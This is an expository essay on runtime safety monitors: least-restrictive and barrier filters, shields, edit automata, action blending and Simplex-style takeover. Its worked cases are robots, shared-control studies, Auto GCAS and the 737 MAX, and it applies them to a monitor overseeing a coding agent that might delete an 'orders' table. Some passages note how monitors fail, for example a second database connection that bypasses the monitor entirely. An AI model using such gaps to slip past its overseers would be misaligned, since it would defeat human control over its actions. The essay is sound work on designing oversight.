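Suppose the robot can slow down by at most 1 m/s each second. Stopping from speed v then takes v²/2 metres, so the largest set contains every state where v²/2 is no more than d. At 1.6 m/s the robot needs 1.28 m to stop, so the least-restrictive filter does nothing until the robot is that far from the wall, and then brakes as hard as it can. The barrier filter starts at 3.2 m, where its limit first drops to 1.6 m/s. It intervenes for more of the journey but makes smaller corrections, and at 3 m it only reduces the speed from 1.6 to 1.5 m/s.

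Adding the closest-action rule to a least-restrictive filter doesn't keep the robot's change small, even though the filter's definition leaves open which safe action should replace an unsafe one. The filter waits as long as possible to intervene, and by then, at 1.28 m and 1.6 m/s, full braking is the only safe action left. The closest safe action is therefore also the most drastic one, whereas intervening earlier would have allowed a small change.

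Early correction slows the robot down. If the agent keeps commanding 1.6 m/s, the robot takes 6.9 seconds to go from 3.2 m away from the wall to 10 cm away under the barrier filter, and 2.4 seconds under the least-restrictive filter.

### A filter for racing drivers

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared the two designs in an experiment with human drivers. The driver takes the agent's place, and a program can change the driver's steering, throttle and brake inputs. Eighty-three volunteers drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit, with a slower car to overtake. After five minutes without help, 29 people drove for ten minutes with a least-restrictive filter, 29 with a filter designed to make small changes, and 25 with none. Everyone was told beforehand that they might receive help, so belief in assistance alone can't explain the differences between the groups.

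Both filters relied on the same neural network, which had learned from more than three weeks of simulated driving. For a state s and an input a, it estimates a safety margin m(s, a). This is the closest the car would come to the track edge or another car if the driver made input a now and the car then drove as safely as possible. Write m(s) for the margin after the best available input. The least-restrictive filter left the driver alone while m(s) was positive, and otherwise gave the car to a fallback controller. The other filter chose the input closest to the driver's own that satisfied

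m(s, a′) ≥ γ · m(s)

where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ at 0.9, for example, a driver who has a margin of 2 m can use up at most 20 cm of it in one step. A γ close to 1 makes the filter act early and gently. With γ at 0, it blocks only inputs that would leave the safe set, so engineers can use this one number to trade rare corrections against small ones.

The small-change filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the least-restrictive one, but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305, on controls scaled from −1 to 1). Drivers felt significantly more in control with the small-change filter. Their ratings were not significantly different from those of people who drove without any filter, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups of this size.

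The gentler corrections didn't make driving less safe. Accidents fell to nearly zero, significantly below the rate for unassisted drivers, and the two filters' accident rates did not differ significantly. Most of the improvement came from cars staying on the track, and the small-change filter did not significantly reduce collisions with the other car. One explanation the researchers offer is that their network treated the other car as part of the environment, not as an opponent that might deliberately swerve. A filter that guarded against every possible swerve would have made overtaking impossible.

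### Projection, replacement and masking

Choosing the closest safe action is called projection. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish it from replacement, where the filter substitutes a safe action that may be unrelated to the proposed one. The substitute can be a random safe action or a fixed response such as stopping. The fixed response may be the only practical choice when there is no time to work out the whole safe set.

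Masking restricts the agent's options before it proposes an action. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a video game that removes attack moves from the menu when no opponent is within reach. The list of permitted actions in Langlois and Everitt's model is also a mask.

Stolz and colleagues propose masks for agents that choose from a continuous range, such as a range of speeds, rather than from a list of actions. One mask cuts off the unsafe part of the agent's probability distribution. Another, the ray mask, squeezes the full range of actions into the safe part. The table applies the ray mask and the other methods to the robot 2 m from the wall. It assumes that the robot can choose any speed from 0 to 2 m/s and that speeds up to 1.0 m/s are safe.

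| Method | Agent picks 1.6 m/s | Agent picks 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Replacement by stopping | 0 | 0.8 |
| Replacement by a random safe speed | anything from 0 to 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Ray mask | 0.87 | 0.6 |

The ray mask slows the robot even when the agent picks a safe speed, so it doesn't meet the second condition for a least-restrictive filter. An agent trained with the mask can learn to allow for the slowdown. The other methods affect learning differently.

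Masking also works only if the safe options are known in advance, and nobody can list every safe command that a coding agent might write. A monitor can still mask whole tools by cutting the agent's permissions for a step.

### Events that a supervisor cannot prevent

Many systems move in separate steps, with no speeds or angles to adjust. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes such a system by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor watches the events so far and decides which events may happen next. It can block some events, but not others, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. It can't force an event to happen, so it can override the system only by blocking events.

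An engineer specifies which sequences of events are acceptable. A supervisor can allow exactly this set only if every acceptable sequence remains acceptable when it continues with an event that nobody can prevent. Otherwise, the supervisor must allow a smaller set that meets this condition. Combining any two sets that meet the condition produces another that does, so there is a single largest set. The supervisor that allows all of it is maximally permissive, because any other correct supervisor allows only some of the same sequences.

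Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is for one animal only, and the supervisor can shut every door except one that the cat uses between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never meet, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The supervisor can't wait until they are in adjacent rooms, because it couldn't stop a cat in room 1 from reaching a mouse in room 3. The maximally permissive solution lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor keeps the mouse shut in its room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor keeps the cat shut in and lets the mouse use three rooms.

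Suppose a coding agent is about to run a clean-up script that would eventually delete `orders`. If nobody can interrupt the script once it is running, the monitor has to stop the agent from starting it, even though starting it deletes nothing.

According to the theory, combining several monitors can also block a task, even if each monitor alone leaves the system a way to finish it. Suppose one rule requires a fresh backup before any deletion, and another forbids the agent to write to the backup storage. The agent could clear the test data under either rule alone, but not under both.

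A shield applies similar reasoning to a learning agent. In the version by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), which Krasowski and colleagues summarise, the engineer writes rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from deleting a table before its backup has finished. Software converts the rules into a state machine and uses it to check each proposed action. The agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield runs the highest-ranked one that is safe.

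The work of building the state machine grows exponentially with the number of states, which limits the method to small problems. Shields therefore usually rely on a simplified, finite-state model, whereas safety filters, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues note, work directly on the original and often continuous system.

### Correcting bad runs and leaving good runs alone

Computer security researchers have asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it may edit a program's actions. In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker compare monitors with different powers. The weakest can only stop the program. Others can also veto single actions by suppressing them, or insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can do all three, so it can replace an action by suppressing it and inserting another.

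They require a monitor to be sound and transparent. A sound monitor's output always obeys the rule, so the monitor must correct bad runs. A transparent monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. A monitor could trivially meet the first requirement alone by blocking everything, or the second alone by blocking nothing.

In one of their examples, users must log in with authentication. An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is acceptable, because the result is the same as if only the authenticated login had happened. When a program attempts an unauthenticated login, the monitor can't let it through, because an authenticated login may never follow. It also can't stop the program, because an authenticated login may come next and make the run acceptable. The monitor can instead suppress the first login and wait. If an authenticated login follows, the result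 is unchanged, and if it doesn't, no unauthenticated login has taken place.

A monitor can also insert a required action that is missing. Passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without having shown one, the monitor inserts the action of showing it to the driver. It does no harm if the passenger shows it again later.

Both solutions depend on a loose reading of transparency, which lets the monitor change a good run as long as the result is equivalent. On a stricter reading, the monitor must release each action of a good run before it considers the next. For programs that can attempt actions in any order, Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor held to this stricter reading can enforce no more rules by suppressing and inserting actions than it could by only stopping the program. In both cases, it can enforce only rules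 whose violation no later action can repair.

The strict reading is usually right for programs that need the result of one action before choosing the next, as language-model agents typically do. If a monitor silently held back a login, the agent would have no output to read, or would have to continue from made-up output. The monitor therefore has to decide on most commands as they arrive, without waiting to see whether the run turns out well.

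*On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) discusses work by Bielova and colleagues, who observed that neither soundness nor transparency limits how much a monitor may change a bad run. When the coding agent tries to delete `orders`, a monitor that ends the session is just as sound and transparent as one that narrows the command to `orders_test`. The closest-action rule would favour the narrower command only if there were a suitable way to measure the distance between actions.

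### When the filter is wrong about what is safe

A filter can guarantee safety only if its model of the world is accurate or errs on the side of caution. Krasowski and colleagues explain that a cautious model can be simpler than reality. The filter then blocks some safe actions but never passes an unsafe one.

The least-restrictive filter leaves the agent alone for longer than the barrier filter does, so it has less room for error. Suppose the robot's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 30 cm and the agent keeps asking for 1.6 m/s. Under the barrier filter, the robot hits the wall at 0.15 m/s, because the filter calculates that there are still 30 cm to go. Under the least-restrictive filter, it hits the wall at 0.77 m/s, about five times as fast.

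The usual remedy is a safety margin. If the filter subtracts 30 cm from every reading, both versions stop in time, but a robot with an accurate sensor can never get closer than 30 cm. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* to filters that steer a language model away from toxic text. Existing barrier filters keep the output on the safe side of a toxicity threshold but can let it come arbitrarily close, which leaves little buffer for modelling errors. Their filter keeps the output at least a fixed distance from the threshold, which they proved for suitable starting conditions and demonstrated on a small model. Such a margin helps with small errors, but not when the classifier that measures toxicity misjudges a text completely.

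A monitor can also fail because it can't observe or produce the relevant actions. Ligatti and colleagues mention programs that access a hardware device directly and monitors that lack a password needed to insert an action. If a coding agent has a second database connection that bypasses the monitor, even a perfect filter would miss what the agent does through it.

### Corrections at the last moment

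A least-restrictive filter waits until only the most drastic response will work, so any delay is dangerous. If the robot's filter reacts 0.1 seconds late at 1.6 m/s, the robot travels another 16 cm before braking and hits the wall at 0.57 m/s. A person asked to approve the braking would be much too slow.

Late corrections can also repeat. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an agent that did not account for its filter kept attempting unsafe actions and triggering overrides, a pattern called chattering. The robot might brake to a safe speed, accelerate again at the agent's request, and then have to brake again.

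A database can reach the last moment for intervention without anything appearing to go wrong. Suppose the coding agent first proposes to delete the backups. A least-restrictive filter would allow this, because the monitor could still protect `orders` by vetoing every later command that would delete it, so the state without backups belongs to the largest set that can be kept safe. But if the monitor then missed a single such command, the orders would be lost for good. A filter with a safety margin would have protected the backups too.

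### Small edits to text commands

Projection works for the robot because similar speeds have similar effects, but commands with similar text can have very different effects. Suppose the coding agent proposes to delete all tables that match `orders*`, where the asterisk stands for any ending. Removing the "s" gives `order*`, which might delete even more. Adding an "x" at the front gives `xorders*`, which is safe but useless because it matches no table. Both are one character away from the original, while the target the user needs, `orders_test`, is five characters away. A filter that looked for the closest safe text would therefore choose a useless command over the right one.

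Krasowski and colleagues note that a distance between actions may not exist when the actions are discrete. Even if a monitor measured distance by the number of tables affected, it would still need information about what the user wanted. Deleting nothing and deleting only `orders_test` are both safe, and the number of deleted tables doesn't show which one completes the task.

Some shields use a ranked list, which avoids the need to define a distance between actions. The agent gives the monitor several commands in order of preference, and the monitor runs the first one that passes its checks. If the coding agent ranked the broad deletion first and the narrow one second, the monitor would reject the first and run the second. This relies on the agent's understanding of the task, so it works only if the agent includes a good alternative in its list.

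A monitor can also leave the rewriting to the agent. In *ToolSafe* (2026), a guard model examines each proposed tool call along with the user's request and the history. It checks whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the call itself is safe. The agent receives this assessment as feedback for its reasoning, so the guard doesn't have to find the right command.

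When a language model controls a physical machine, a filter can adjust the model's commands after they have been converted to numbers. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes barrier filters that do this just before the commands reach the motors. If the model tells a robot to hurry to the wall and another program converts this to a speed of 1.6 m/s, the filter can reduce the speed to 1.0 m/s without interpreting the sentence. A filter can't adjust a command to delete a database table this way, because the command is never converted to a quantity that could be reduced.

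## Can the monitor's action and the agent's be averaged?

Unlike a safety filter, blending mixes two controllers' actions at every step, so both always affect what happens. The executed action is a weighted average:

a′ = (1 − α)·a + α·m

Here a is the agent's proposed action, m is the action the monitor would take, and α is the monitor's share of control, from 0 to 1.

At 2 m from the wall, the barrier filter limited the robot to 1.0 m/s. If the agent proposes 1.6 m/s and the monitor would drive at 0.4 m/s, an α of 0.5 gives 1.0 m/s, which is right at the limit, but an α of 0.25 gives 1.3 m/s, which is too fast. If the agent instead proposes a safe 0.8 m/s, an α of 0.5 slows the robot to 0.6 m/s unnecessarily. The formula doesn't include the limit, so whether the blended speed is safe depends on the choice of α.

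In most research on blending, a person steers a robot with help from a program, with the person in the agent's place and the program in the monitor's. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, give the usual reason for combining the two. The person knows what to look for in a cupboard and that a glass of water needs more care than a box of tissues, but steering a robot arm through every movement is slow and tiring.

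### Choosing the weight

Engineers call the rule that sets α an arbitration function. The simplest is a constant, but a constant that suits one situation can fail in a very similar one. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, simulated a robot following a recorded path that an obstacle now blocked, while a simulated operator steered away from the obstacle. The recorded path could have a weight of up to 0.6 without a collision when the obstacle was in one position, but only up to 0.1 when it was in another.

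Many systems instead raise α as the program becomes more confident about the person's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa used a simple measure of confidence:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the object that the program predicts the person wants, and D is a fixed distance beyond which the confidence c is zero. In the "timid" mode, α rises with c but levels off before the program has full control. In the "aggressive" mode, the program takes full control once c passes a minimum. c can be high even when the program is wrong, because a person may pass close to one object while reaching for another. Some systems set α to 0 when the person's movements fit none of the goals the program knows.

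Arbitration can also depend on danger. In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) give the example of a wheelchair sharing a room with a robotic vacuum cleaner. The person's commands might get a weight of only 0.1 where a collision is likely.

If α can only be 0 or 1, blending becomes switching, because one controller's action runs unchanged. Oh and colleagues describe switching as blending with a step function. Replacing a command or taking over a session is therefore the case where α is 1, and so is a veto if m means doing nothing.

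### Two safe ways around an obstacle

Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle that blocks every direction within 15 degrees of straight ahead. The agent steers 30 degrees to the right, and the monitor would steer 30 degrees to the left. Either action would avoid the obstacle, but averaging them with equal weights sends the car straight into it. If the monitor's action has weight α and the agent's has weight 1 − α, the car heads 30 − 60α degrees to the right, so it crashes for every α between 0.25 and 0.75.

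The average of two safe speeds was always safe for the robot near the wall because its safe speeds formed one unbroken range, but the car's safe headings form two ranges with the obstacle between them. A safety filter on the averaged command would prevent the crash, but the two closest safe headings, 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right, are equally close, so the filter would have no basis for choosing between them. Both headings also only just clear the obstacle.

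Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that the error lies in reducing each controller to a single action before combining them. The program may know several good paths, but a linear blend uses only its favourite. He proposes giving each possible path a probability and choosing the person's path h and the program's path r together, so as to maximise

p(h) · p(r) · exp(−(h − r)² / 2γ)

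The first factor measures how likely the person is to want path h, and the second measures how safe and efficient path r is. The last factor measures how well the two paths agree, and a small γ penalises disagreement heavily. The robot then follows r.

In the car example, suppose the program gives a weight of 0.6 to passing 30 degrees left and 0.4 to passing 20 degrees right, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees around each. Suppose also that the person's command of 30 degrees right is exact and that γ is 100. The agreement factor makes the path on the right about 800,000 times as good as the one on the left, even though the program gave the left slightly more weight. The car therefore steers 22 degrees right.

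This is still an average, but of 30 and 20 degrees right instead of 30 right and 30 left. When the person's command is exact and the program has only one good path, with variance σ², Trautman's method reduces to the blending formula with

α = γ / (γ + σ²)

In the example, this is 100 / 125 = 0.8, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22. His method therefore finds a path that suits both controllers before averaging.

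Trautman proves that a linear blend is in general suboptimal if either controller has more than one plausible path, however agreement is measured. The blend can still be right when the two controllers' preferred paths are close. He also objects to systems that infer a goal from the person's input, plan a path to that goal, and then average the path with the same input, because they count the input twice as evidence. These arguments are mathematical, and he ran no experiments. His method also requires a good model of what the person might want, which is often the hardest thing to obtain.

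### Averaging costs instead of actions

A program can also help without first deciding which goal the person has. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, treat the goal as a hidden part of the state. The program holds a probability b(g) for each possible goal g and updates it as the person moves the controls. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

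a′ = the action â that minimises Σ b(g) · C_g(s, â), summed over all goals g

Here C_g(s, â) is the total cost of taking action â now and then acting as well as possible for goal g. An exact solution would also have to account for everything the program might learn later, which is too much to compute. Hindsight optimisation instead assumes that the goal will become known after the next step, so the program never acts just to find out what the person wants.

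Suppose a robot hand is 1 m from two cups that stand 20 cm apart, and the person might want either. A program that waits until it is confident which cup the person wants gives no help for most of the way. Hindsight optimisation moves the hand forward at once, because moving 50 cm forward cuts the distance to each cup from about 100 cm to 51 cm. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) note in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* that the result between two goals can resemble confidence-based blending.

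At the obstacle, the same method steers to one side. Suppose passing on either side has a penalty of 10 if the person wants that side and 14 if they want the other, while a crash has a penalty of 1,000. If the person probably wants the right (60%), the expected penalty is 11.6 for going right, 12.4 for going left, and 1,000 for going straight. Unlike averaging the steering angles, averaging the penalties takes the danger of going straight into account.

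Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, call methods of this kind policy shaping. The person's input goes into the program, and only the program's output reaches the robot, whereas in blending the person and the program send separate signals that the system combines. The two drawbacks they list are that policy shaping takes more computation and that users report feeling less comfortable with it, even in some situations where they perform better.

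A program can learn such corrections from experience. Yousefi and colleagues summarise work by Reddy and colleagues (2018) in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The system then looks for an action that performs well and is close to the person's. It doesn't need an explicit model of how the person behaves.

Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, can correct actions too. A program adds some noise to the person's command, and a model trained on successful runs removes it. The result tends to resemble an action from those runs, and more noise allows a larger correction. If successful drivers always passed the obstacle on one side or the other, the model should turn a straight-ahead command toward one of the sides.

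Maeda does not use α. His program pulls the robot towards a goal roughly as a spring would, and the person can push it off course. When the person stops pushing, the robot curves back towards the goal from wherever it is. In tests with 11 people, performance was comparable to steering by hand, and people often had to intervene over 60% less.

### How much help people wanted

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their timid and aggressive modes with eight students, who moved a robot arm by moving their own arms. The students had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half the tasks the program headed for that object, and in the other half it initially headed for the nearer one. The researchers also varied how hard the object was to grasp.

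| Task | Faster mode | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, program right | about the same | opinions split |
| Hard, program right | aggressive | aggressive |
| Easy, program wrong | timid | timid |
| Hard, program wrong | timid | timid |

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. They took 30.1 seconds longer when the program was wrong, and 19.4 seconds longer in aggressive mode than in timid mode. The second figure is weak evidence about programs that are usually right, because the researchers made this one wrong half the time. On hard tasks where the program was right, every participant was faster with aggressive help.

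Participants mostly preferred the faster mode, but on easy tasks where the program was right, some chose timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Participants also said that after seeing the program make a mistake they no longer trusted the aggressive mode, and that they couldn't tell from the robot's movement whether it was heading for the right object. In a later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that arbitration should depend on the program's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

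Javdani, Admoni and colleagues found a similar gap between speed and preference. In a grasping study with 10 people, hindsight optimisation was faster than blending, yet people leaned towards blending, though not by a statistically significant margin. In a second study with 23 people, in which a robot arm helped with feeding, full autonomy was fastest.

A program can interfere less without slowing the person down. Oh and colleagues had 16 people use a joystick to carry a cylinder past a pole with a simulated robot arm. Their method makes large changes to the person's command only where the program's recommended direction changes sharply, such as near an obstacle or a goal. People took 12.7 seconds on average with this method and 15.2 seconds with timid linear blending, and the executed command stayed much closer to their own. When two objects stood close together, blending often pulled the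 arm towards the wrong one, and people had to push hard the other way.

### Choosing between commands at random

Cubuktepe and colleagues point out that "up" and "right" can't be blended into another command if a robot can only move one square at a time. The probabilities of the two commands can be. If π is the agent's policy and π_M is the monitor's, the blended policy is

P(a′ | s) = (1 − α(s)) · π(a′ | s) + α(s) · π_M(a′ | s)

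This is like tossing a weighted coin to decide whose command runs, with a weight that can differ from state to state. The executed command is always one that the agent or the monitor might have chosen. At the obstacle, a single toss sends the car left or right, never straight ahead. A new toss every tenth of a second would be dangerous, because the left and right turns would largely cancel out.

The weights and the monitor's policy must therefore account for where a sequence of choices leads. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) shows how to calculate them in a small example. A robot chooses twice in a row between a risky action that goes wrong 60% of the time and a cautious one that goes wrong 40% of the time. It reaches a bad state only if both chosen actions go wrong. If a person picks the actions at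 random, the probability of reaching that state is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the specification allows at most 0.21.

The smallest change that meets the specification reduces the probability of the risky action from 50% to 29%. Each choice then goes wrong with probability 0.29 × 0.6 + 0.71 × 0.4 = 0.458, and both go wrong with probability 0.21. If the person and the program have equal weight, the program must pick the risky action only 8% of the time, because the average of 50% and 8% is 29%. If the person's weight exceeds about 58%, even a program that always picks the cautious action can't meet the specification.

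For larger problems, Cubuktepe and colleagues search for the blended policy that meets the specification with the smallest maximum change to any action's probability. They guess a maximum change, check whether any policy within it is safe enough, and halve the range of possible answers after each check. Ten rounds locate the answer to within 0.001.

In their wheelchair simulation, one participant's driving style reached the exit without a collision 54.6% of the time. The researchers required at least 70%, and their method met that requirement without changing any action's probability by more than 3 percentage points. Stricter requirements need larger changes. In a drone simulation with a required success rate of 90%, the changes were as large as 10 percentage points under a loose time limit and 60 under a tight one.

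These guarantees hold only if the model of the room is accurate and the person doesn't adapt their driving to the assistance, an assumption Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that it takes 1,060 demonstrations to be 99% sure that the predicted success rate is within 5 percentage points of the person's real one.

### What can be averaged in a software agent

One reason to blend a program's commands with a person's is to leave the person some control, but this can reduce safety. In Jansen and colleagues' wheelchair simulation, the program's own policy succeeded 90.6% of the time and the blend only 74.7%. There is no comparable reason to leave a coding agent some control, so blending its action with the monitor's is worthwhile only if the agent and the monitor each have information the other lacks.

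The two actions can be averaged when they are amounts or rates. If the agent proposes deleting test records in batches of 10,000 and the monitor proposes batches of 1,000, batches of 5,500 are a workable compromise. If both estimate how many servers a website needs, and their errors are independent and equally large, the average has half the error variance of either estimate.

Averaging two numbers can still be a mistake when each depends on a different explanation of what happened. Suppose a customer asks for a refund. The agent concludes that an €80 item arrived broken and proposes to refund €80. The monitor concludes that the item was fine but late, and would refund only the €10 delivery fee. The average, €45, is wrong under either explanation. Refunding that amount makes sense only if the company cares mainly about avoiding large errors. If every wrong refund leads to a complaint, €45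 is the worst choice because it guarantees a complaint.

Commands such as deleting `orders*` and deleting `orders_test` have no midpoint. A monitor could choose between them at random, but this is a poor way to prevent a disaster. In the earlier example, the agent proposes the broad deletion with probability 0.6. If the monitor would always run the narrow deletion and had 90% of the weight, the broad one would still run 6% of the time. Reducing this to 0.5% would require giving the monitor over 99% of the weight. A monitor that has already recognised the broad deletion as harmful can block it.

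Averaging beliefs is more promising than averaging actions. Suppose the agent and the monitor disagree about whether the user wants the test table removed or only emptied, and their combined estimate is a 60% chance that the user wants it removed. The loss might be 20 if the table has to be rebuilt, but only 1 if an emptied table has to be removed later. Removing the table then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8, and emptying it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The monitor should empty the table, even though the user probably wants it removed. This is the same calculation as in hindsight optimisation. It requires a list of candidate actions and an estimate of the loss from each if the user meant something else, but no measure of distance between commands.

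## When should a monitor take over, and how does it hand control back?

If a monitor can't find a small correction or a sensible average, it can temporarily take full control. Engineers often organise such takeovers with the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but unverified controller, a simpler fallback controller that has been proved safe, and a switch that selects which one acts.

The switch relies on the idea of a recoverable state. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a state is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from there, is certain to keep the system safe from then on. Call the set of these states R. At each check, the rule is

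a′ = a if every state the system could reach before the next check is in R, and otherwise the fallback controller's action

This rule doesn't depend on how good the agent is. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety proof whenever they change the agent. They still have to prove that the fallback works and that the switch acts in time.

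### Fifty metres from an obstacle

Suppose an agent is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback controller can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m. If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the braking, the car covers another 10 m, so the monitor must decide to take over while the car is at least 50 m from the obstacle. If it waits until 49 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

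The 50 m figure assumes that the agent keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the agent could accelerate at 3 m/s² for that half second, the monitor would need 57 m. The figure also assumes a dry road. If the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², a monitor that still switches at 50 m lets the car hit the obstacle at 9 m/s.

A slow monitor has to take over earlier. A two-second delay would add 40 m instead of 10 m, so the monitor would have to switch at 80 m. If the agent always brakes by itself at 70 m, the slower monitor interrupts it every time, while a monitor with a half-second delay never does.

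R also depends on what the fallback can do. A fallback that can steer around the obstacle as well as brake can take over later than one that can only brake. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses several trusted controllers for this reason, and works out the recoverable states for current conditions instead of relying on one worst case. In a test on a physical robot whose main controller had learned by imitation, the switching decision took at most 4.13 milliseconds, in which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s would travel only about 8 cm.

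### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this design to fighter aircraft, with the pilot in the agent's place. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor called three times over the radio, but the unconscious pilot couldn't respond. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

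The system's designers ranked doing no harm first among its aims, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. To avoid doing harm, the system never starts its manoeuvre during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. The pilot can also interrupt the manoeuvre. To avoid interfering, the system stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying.

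The system waits until a collision is very close because pilots would resent an earlier takeover. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they felt they had to. The researchers concluded from the pilots' choices that a takeover would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. By then, an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 m in 1.5 seconds.

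One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Suppose the system prevents 90% of crashes when it is on, and acting earlier would raise this to 95%. If the extra interruptions led more than about 5% of pilots to turn it off, acting earlier would prevent fewer crashes overall.

Auto GCAS returns control as soon as it calculates that the aircraft will clear the terrain, without checking whether the pilot has recovered. In the 2016 case, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder. If he had stayed unconscious and the aircraft had dived again, the system would have had to detect the new danger and take over again.

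NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* credits it with saving three F-22s. These counts are good evidence that the automatic pull-up works, especially when the pilot was unconscious, but we can't tell from them how often the system pulled up unnecessarily. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy is extending the system to Super Hornets and Growlers.

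### Repeated overrides from one faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), that could push the nose down against the pilots' wishes. It did so when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, appeared too high. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Bishoftu, killing all 157 people on board.

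In both accidents, MCAS responded to false readings. One of the nine contributing factors listed in the Indonesian investigators' final report is that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The Ethiopian final report gives repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

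MCAS could act again about five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, and the Lion Air crew corrected it more than 20 times. During development, Boeing had also raised the limit on how far one activation could move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so each false activation could move it about four times as far.

The safety analysis relied on pilots to correct such errors. Boeing followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air pilots took longer. According to the Indonesian report, they did not understand the chain of events or know how to resolve it.

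Investigators disagree about whether the Ethiopian crew could have saved their aircraft. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that a bird had probably broken the sensor, and noted that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months earlier. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB argued the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The Ethiopian report, however, called the activation system "unrecoverable". Even if the NTSB is right, the design made the aircraft's safety depend on two people diagnosing a fault close to the ground while dealing with several alarms at once.

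### How much evidence a takeover needs

Requiring two sensors to agree can greatly reduce false activations. Suppose the angle of attack is dangerous on one flight in 100,000, and each sensor falsely reports danger equally often. With one sensor, about half of all activations are false. With two sensors that fail independently, both give a false alarm on only one flight in 10 billion. The system may then fail to act when one sensor is broken, but a broken sensor and a real danger would rarely coincide.

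Using several sensors helps much less if they share a cause of failure, such as ice. Software monitors can have the same problem. If a mislabelled configuration file causes the coding agent to misidentify a database as a test database, a second language model that reads the same file may make the same mistake. Checking the server's address would provide better evidence than adding a third model.

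A person's correction is also evidence that the system is wrong. Suppose half of a system's activations are wrong, and pilots counter 95% of the wrong ones but only 10% of the right ones. After one correction, the probability that the system is wrong rises from 50% to about 90%. A second correction would raise it to about 99% if it were independent of the first, but it often won't be, because a disoriented pilot may counter a correct system repeatedly. Still, a system that starts afresh after every correction discards this evidence.

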